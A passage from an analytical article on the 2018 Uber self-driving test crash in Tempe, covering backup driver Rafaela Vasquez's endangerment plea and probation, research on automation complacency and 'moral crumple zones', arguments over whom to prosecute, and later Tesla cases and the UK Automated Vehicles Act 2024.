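There is real doubt that Vasquez was watching *The Voice*, but little evidence that she was reading work messages. The difference could have decided the case, because a jury would have found it much harder to call her conduct a gross deviation if her employer required it. The argument about causation would have stayed the same, since reading Slack would have taken her eyes off the road just as television would. No trial resolved the dispute. Bryant Walker Smith, the law professor who had commented on Polk's letter, called for the NTSB to revisit it.

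### The plea and the sentence

The court had set a tentative trial date of 10 August 2021, but the case never went to trial. On 28 July 2023 Vasquez pleaded guilty before Garbarino to endangerment. Arizona Revised Statutes *§ 13-1201* (2023) defines this as recklessly endangering another person with a substantial risk of imminent death or physical injury. The offence is a class 6 felony if the risk is of imminent death, and otherwise a misdemeanor.

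Recklessness is more culpable than criminal negligence because a reckless person consciously disregards a risk that a negligent person fails to notice. Vasquez therefore formally admitted to a worse state of mind than the one in the indictment. But endangerment does not require anyone to be killed or injured, so the plea did not require her to admit that she had caused Herzberg's death.

Tempe detectives had originally wanted a manslaughter charge, which under Arizona Revised Statutes *§ 13-1103 Manslaughter; classification* (2018) includes recklessly causing a death. Endangerment also requires recklessness, but does not require a death.

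Each side had reasons to accept the plea agreement. Prosecutors no longer had to prove that an attentive driver would have saved Herzberg, or defend their account of the phones in front of a jury. Vasquez avoided the risk of at least four years in prison. The two sides may have chosen endangerment more for its lighter penalty than because they agreed about what she knew on the night of the crash. The offence also does not depend on which phone she was looking at, and her lawyers still maintained that she had been reading work messages.

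At the hearing, Morrison asked for six months of unsupervised probation. According to Newsday (2023), he told Garbarino that Uber should share the blame because it had failed to take precautions. He said that with Vasquez alone in the car, a crash was "not a question of if but when". The prosecutor, Tiffany Brady, told the judge that Vasquez "had one job and one job only", which was to watch the road. Newsday does not report that she asked for a particular sentence. Garbarino imposed three years of supervised probation. Mitchell said afterwards that her office considered the sentence appropriate, given the mitigating and aggravating factors.

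Vasquez was convicted of an undesignated felony, which a court could reclassify as a misdemeanor if she completed her probation. Scripps News said the plea agreement would reclassify it, while Newsday said only that this could happen.

July 2026 marked three years since the sentencing. A news search in December 2026 found no report that Vasquez's probation had ended or that a court had reclassified the conviction. Either could have happened without press coverage, and only the court's records would show whether it did.

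## Whether the backup driver should bear the blame

Psychologists knew decades before the crash that people are bad at watching machines that seldom fail. In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) wrote that engineers who design automated plants regard human operators as unreliable and automate whatever they can, but then leave a person with the "very boring but very responsible" job of noticing when the automation goes wrong. Drawing on earlier vigilance experiments, she wrote that even highly motivated people cannot keep watching effectively for more than about half an hour when very little happens.

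Bainbridge thought automatic alarms should do this kind of monitoring. She wanted a reliable automatic response to failures that develop within a few seconds. If engineers could not provide one and the consequences of failure were unacceptable, she thought they should not build the process. Uber ATG did almost the opposite when it made its software hold back hard braking and relied on the backup driver to step in.

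Automation complacency is a slightly different problem from tiredness or boredom. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) produced the first experimental evidence of its effect on performance. Their participants steered and managed fuel by hand in a simulated flight while an automated routine checked for faults. They missed more of the routine's failures when its reliability stayed constant than when it varied. But when monitoring was their only task, they detected failures very efficiently, however reliable the routine was.

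Parasuraman and Manzey reviewed the research in *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* (2010) and concluded that complacency affects experts as well as novices and that simple practice does not overcome it. They linked complacency to competition for attention, in which people who trust a machine attend to their other tasks instead of monitoring it.

People become more complacent when failures are rare, because they learn from each uneventful check that they did not need to look. In *Death By Uber 3*, Marc Green, a human-factors consultant who runs the website Visual Expert, describes a simulator study by Fu and colleagues (2020) that shows this with pedestrians. In the first set of trials, the simulated car failed to detect some of the pedestrians who crossed in front of it, and the people supervising it stayed alert and braked in time. In the second set, the car stopped for every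 pedestrian until the last trial, when it failed and most of the cars hit the pedestrian.

Green also reports an experiment by Merat and Jamson (2009) in which a vehicle appeared from the left three seconds before it entered the participant's lane. People driving manually responded in about 0.9 seconds, while those supervising a highly automated car took about 2.4 seconds. The session lasted only 40 minutes, whereas Vasquez had spent months in Uber's cars.

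### The moral crumple zone

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2016), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argued that when an automated system fails, the blame can fall on a human operator who barely controls it. She called such an operator a "moral crumple zone" because the operator protects the system by absorbing blame, much as a car's crumple zone protects the driver by absorbing the force of a collision.

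One of her examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. Operators shut off pumps supplying cooling water, and early news coverage blamed human error. But the control room had no direct indicator of the water level in the steam generator, and the reading the operators relied on was misleading. Managers had also ignored recurring problems with the filters, one of which clogged before the accident.

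The published version of *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) opens with the Tempe crash, although Elish first posted the paper two years before Herzberg's death. She describes how news coverage soon turned to the backup driver as the cause, and questions whether anyone should have been given that role. She also notes that Google had changed the direction of its self-driving project after deciding it could not reasonably solve the problem of handing control back to a person in difficult situations.

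Her idea only partly fits Vasquez's case. Vasquez had no say in how the software classified pedestrians or when it braked, and it gave her no warning until 0.2 seconds before impact. But the operators at Three Mile Island made bad decisions because their instruments gave misleading readings, while Vasquez could have looked through the windscreen and braked. The idea fits the outcome better, because Vasquez was convicted and nobody who designed the system or her job was charged.

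### The case for prosecuting her

Uber paid Vasquez, the backup driver, to watch the road and so protect people like Herzberg, who had not agreed to take part in a test of experimental software. A motorist who killed someone while watching television could expect to be charged, and it would be strange to hold a paid backup driver to a lower standard.

Vasquez also knew what the job required. The NTSB ruled out a lack of experience or knowledge of the system as a factor in the crash. Its vice chairman, Bruce Landsberg, wrote in a separate statement that she knew drivers were not allowed to use phones while the car was moving.

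Her defenders can reply that Uber had given her a task that people cannot do well for long, even with training. This is a good answer to the charge that her mind wandered, but a weaker one to the charge that she was watching a show, because leaving a phone in a bag does not take sustained attention. *The Voice* was already streaming when the trip began, and her longest look away from the road came about 15 minutes later, well within Bainbridge's half hour. The timing does not rule out complacency, which could have built up over weeks of quiet shifts.

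That argument assumes she was watching the show, which no court established. If she was only listening to it and looking down at work messages, as her lawyers said, Uber would bear much of the blame for her distraction.

The prosecution also had to show that watching the road would have saved Herzberg. Green argues in *Death By Uber 4* that it probably would not have, because Herzberg wore dark clothes, pushed a bicycle without lights and crossed where drivers would not expect her, and because supervisors of automated cars react slowly. He concludes that looking away "had no effect on the outcome" and that prosecutors should not have charged Vasquez. Yet in the previous part of his series, he accepts that her chances of avoiding the crash, though very low, would have been higher if she had been looking.

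The reaction times he cites are less favourable to his argument than he suggests. A supervisor who took 2.4 seconds to respond would have covered 64.5 feet in each of them at 44 mph, and the Volvo then needed about 70 feet to stop:

distance needed = 64.5 × 2.4 + 70 ≈ 225 feet

The NTSB thought an attentive driver could have noticed Herzberg from 243 feet away, which would have left this supervisor about 18 feet to spare. But at 143 feet, the sighting distance Tempe detectives used, the car would have reached her before the supervisor braked. Green also argues that real supervisors would be slower than volunteers in a short experiment, who know researchers are watching them. A jury could reasonably have doubted that Vasquez's inattention caused the death, but Green goes too far in saying that her inattention made no difference.

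Another reason to prosecute is deterrence, since some backup drivers will ignore the road if they face no legal consequences. But the threat of prison can only influence choices, such as whether to pick up a phone, and cannot stop attention from drifting. Uber threatened to dismiss drivers who used their phones, yet caught 18 who did so anyway, probably because they thought they were unlikely to be found out. More frequent checks of the camera footage would probably have deterred them better than a criminal charge two and a half years after a crash.

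### "Deliberate" distraction and "typical" complacency

Green mainly criticizes the NTSB for reaching a conclusion that contradicts its own analysis. The agency explained that people are very poor at monitoring automated systems for failures. It then named the backup driver's inattention as the probable cause and listed Uber's failures only as contributing factors. Green suspects that investigators tend to blame whoever had the last chance to prevent an accident. He cites a study by Holden (2009) of 27 accidents investigated by the NTSB, 26 of which were attributed to a human.

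He also finds the ranking inconsistent. Herzberg's decision to cross and the software's errors came just before the collision too, but the agency treated her decision as a contributing factor and did not mention the software in its statement of probable cause.

Green is right that the NTSB did not explain why Vasquez's failure ranked above Uber's. But he is wrong to say that it named her as the sole cause, since it listed five contributing factors and, in its findings, criticised Uber's handling of the software's limitations. It is also consistent to say that Vasquez failed at her job and that Uber had made this failure likely.

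Green supports his argument with a passage that explains Vasquez's behaviour as "Automation complacency!" He attributes the passage to the NTSB's report, but it comes from Landsberg's separate statement. Landsberg thought Uber's managers had become complacent too. He used the same exclamation about the company's decision to remove the second person from the car, which he believed it had made partly because testing was going so well.

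The NTSB's report calls Vasquez's 26.5-second look on her first loop a clear example of "deliberate engagement in visual distraction". In its findings, it calls the prolonged distraction that led her to miss Herzberg "a typical effect of automation complacency". The two descriptions are compatible, because people often deliberately repeat a bad choice when experience has led them to believe it is safe, as many motorists do when they speed on an empty road. Complacency can therefore explain why someone would stream a show at the wheel without excusing it.

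Complacency affects how guilty a backup driver is. Someone lulled by months of uneventful driving may no longer notice the danger, which is closer to negligence than to recklessness. The NTSB's explanation therefore fits the original charge of negligent homicide better than Vasquez's guilty plea to endangerment. Prosecutors could have answered that she knew of the danger from her training and the phone ban. But a driver can know a safety rule and still not believe, on her 73rd trip around the same loop, that breaking it might kill someone.

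### The case against prosecuting her

Uber had removed safeguards against driver distraction by taking the second person out of the car and rarely checking the cameras. The NTSB concluded that the company's poor safety culture had contributed to Vasquez's "extended distraction".

After the crash, Uber ATG made changes that it could have made earlier. It put a second person back in the car and installed a camera system that sounded a chime and sent a report to a supervisor when the driver looked away for several seconds. Vasquez's shifts had lasted ten and a half hours, and the company now limited time in the driver's seat to four hours per shift, with a compulsory break after two.

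These changes are strong evidence against Uber, but they do not clear Vasquez. An employer shares responsibility for a dangerous lapse if it made the lapse more likely, but the employee can still be at fault.

Critics also object that only the person with the least power faced prison. Executives had decided how to staff the cars, what the software would do in an emergency and how closely to supervise the drivers. Gizmodo wrote before the indictment that Vasquez might be held more accountable than anyone else. Robbie Miller, the Uber manager whose warning came before the crash, thought she bore some responsibility but had been treated unfairly.

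Miller's position is the most convincing. Vasquez was treated unequally because Uber escaped prosecution, though that does not make her innocent. Prosecutors can choose whom to charge and what sentence to seek, and they can reasonably be expected to consider how much each party contributed to a death. The disparity is a good argument for leniency towards Vasquez and for a more serious investigation of Uber's managers.

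### Whom to charge

Arizona prosecuted only the driver, which was the easiest case to bring. Prosecutors had video of her looking away from the road, while a case against Uber would have required them to prove the guilt of a particular senior manager. But companies learn from this approach that they can pass the criminal risk of a badly designed job to the employee who does it. Streetsblog's *Uber Got Off the Hook for Killing a Pedestrian* (2019) argued that the decision not to charge Uber signalled that technology companies would go unpunished for taking "egregious risks".

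Charging both Vasquez and Uber would have matched the evidence better, at least if investigators had found a manager who understood the danger and ignored it. A jury could then also have considered whether Uber's decisions were crimes, rather than hearing about them only as part of Vasquez's defence.

The remaining option was to charge nobody and leave the matter to civil courts and regulators. Green comes close to this position, arguing that criminalising foreseeable human error does not make the public safer. Civil law can make a company pay without proof of a crime, and regulators can require safeguards before anyone dies. Here, though, neither did much to hold Uber to account. The company settled with Herzberg's family within two weeks, before many of the facts were public, and Fortune (2018) pointed out that this avoided a court precedent on liability. Arizona had hardly any rules for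 a regulator to enforce. Without a prosecution, no court would have publicly examined who was responsible for the death.

### Later cases and laws

Prosecutors in California brought a similar case against Kevin Aziz Riad, whose Tesla was running on Autopilot, the company's driver-assistance system, when it left a motorway in Gardena in December 2019. The car ran a red light and hit another car, killing Gilberto Alcazar Lopez and Maria Guadalupe Nieves-Lopez. Riad pleaded no contest to two counts of vehicular manslaughter and received two years' probation in 2023, while Tesla faced no charges.

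As in Arizona, the person at the wheel got probation and the company avoided prosecution. But Riad was driving his own car, which Tesla sold on the understanding that the driver remained responsible. Vasquez was hired to test an experimental system, and her employer set her hours and removed the colleague who would have sat beside her. She therefore had a better argument that a company should share the blame, although she also had professional training that Riad lacked.

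A civil jury divided the blame between the driver and the manufacturer in *Benavides v. Tesla*. In April 2019 George McGee was driving a Tesla on Autopilot in Key Largo, Florida, when he dropped his phone and reached for it. The car went through a junction and hit a parked vehicle, killing Naibel Benavides Leon and seriously injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo. In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami found McGee 67 percent responsible and Tesla 33 percent. It ordered Tesla to pay about $243 million, including $200 million in punitive damages. Tesla said it would appeal.

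McGee, like Vasquez, was distracted while an automated system controlled the steering, but he was a customer and had his foot on the accelerator, which overrode the car's cruise control. The civil jury could also assign each party a percentage of the fault, on a lower standard of proof, while a criminal jury could only have found Vasquez guilty or not guilty. Uber settled with Herzberg's family, so no civil jury decided how much of the fault was the company's.

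Britain has tried to settle the question in advance. Under the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, a company must take responsibility for how an authorised self-driving car behaves. The person in the driver's seat generally cannot be prosecuted for the way the car drives itself, but must take over when the car gives a proper signal to do so. The Act became law in May 2024, and in June 2025 the government said it planned to implement the Act fully in the second half of 2027.

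This protection would not have covered Vasquez. The Act counts a car as travelling autonomously only if nobody is monitoring it or its surroundings in order to intervene immediately, and her job was to do that monitoring.
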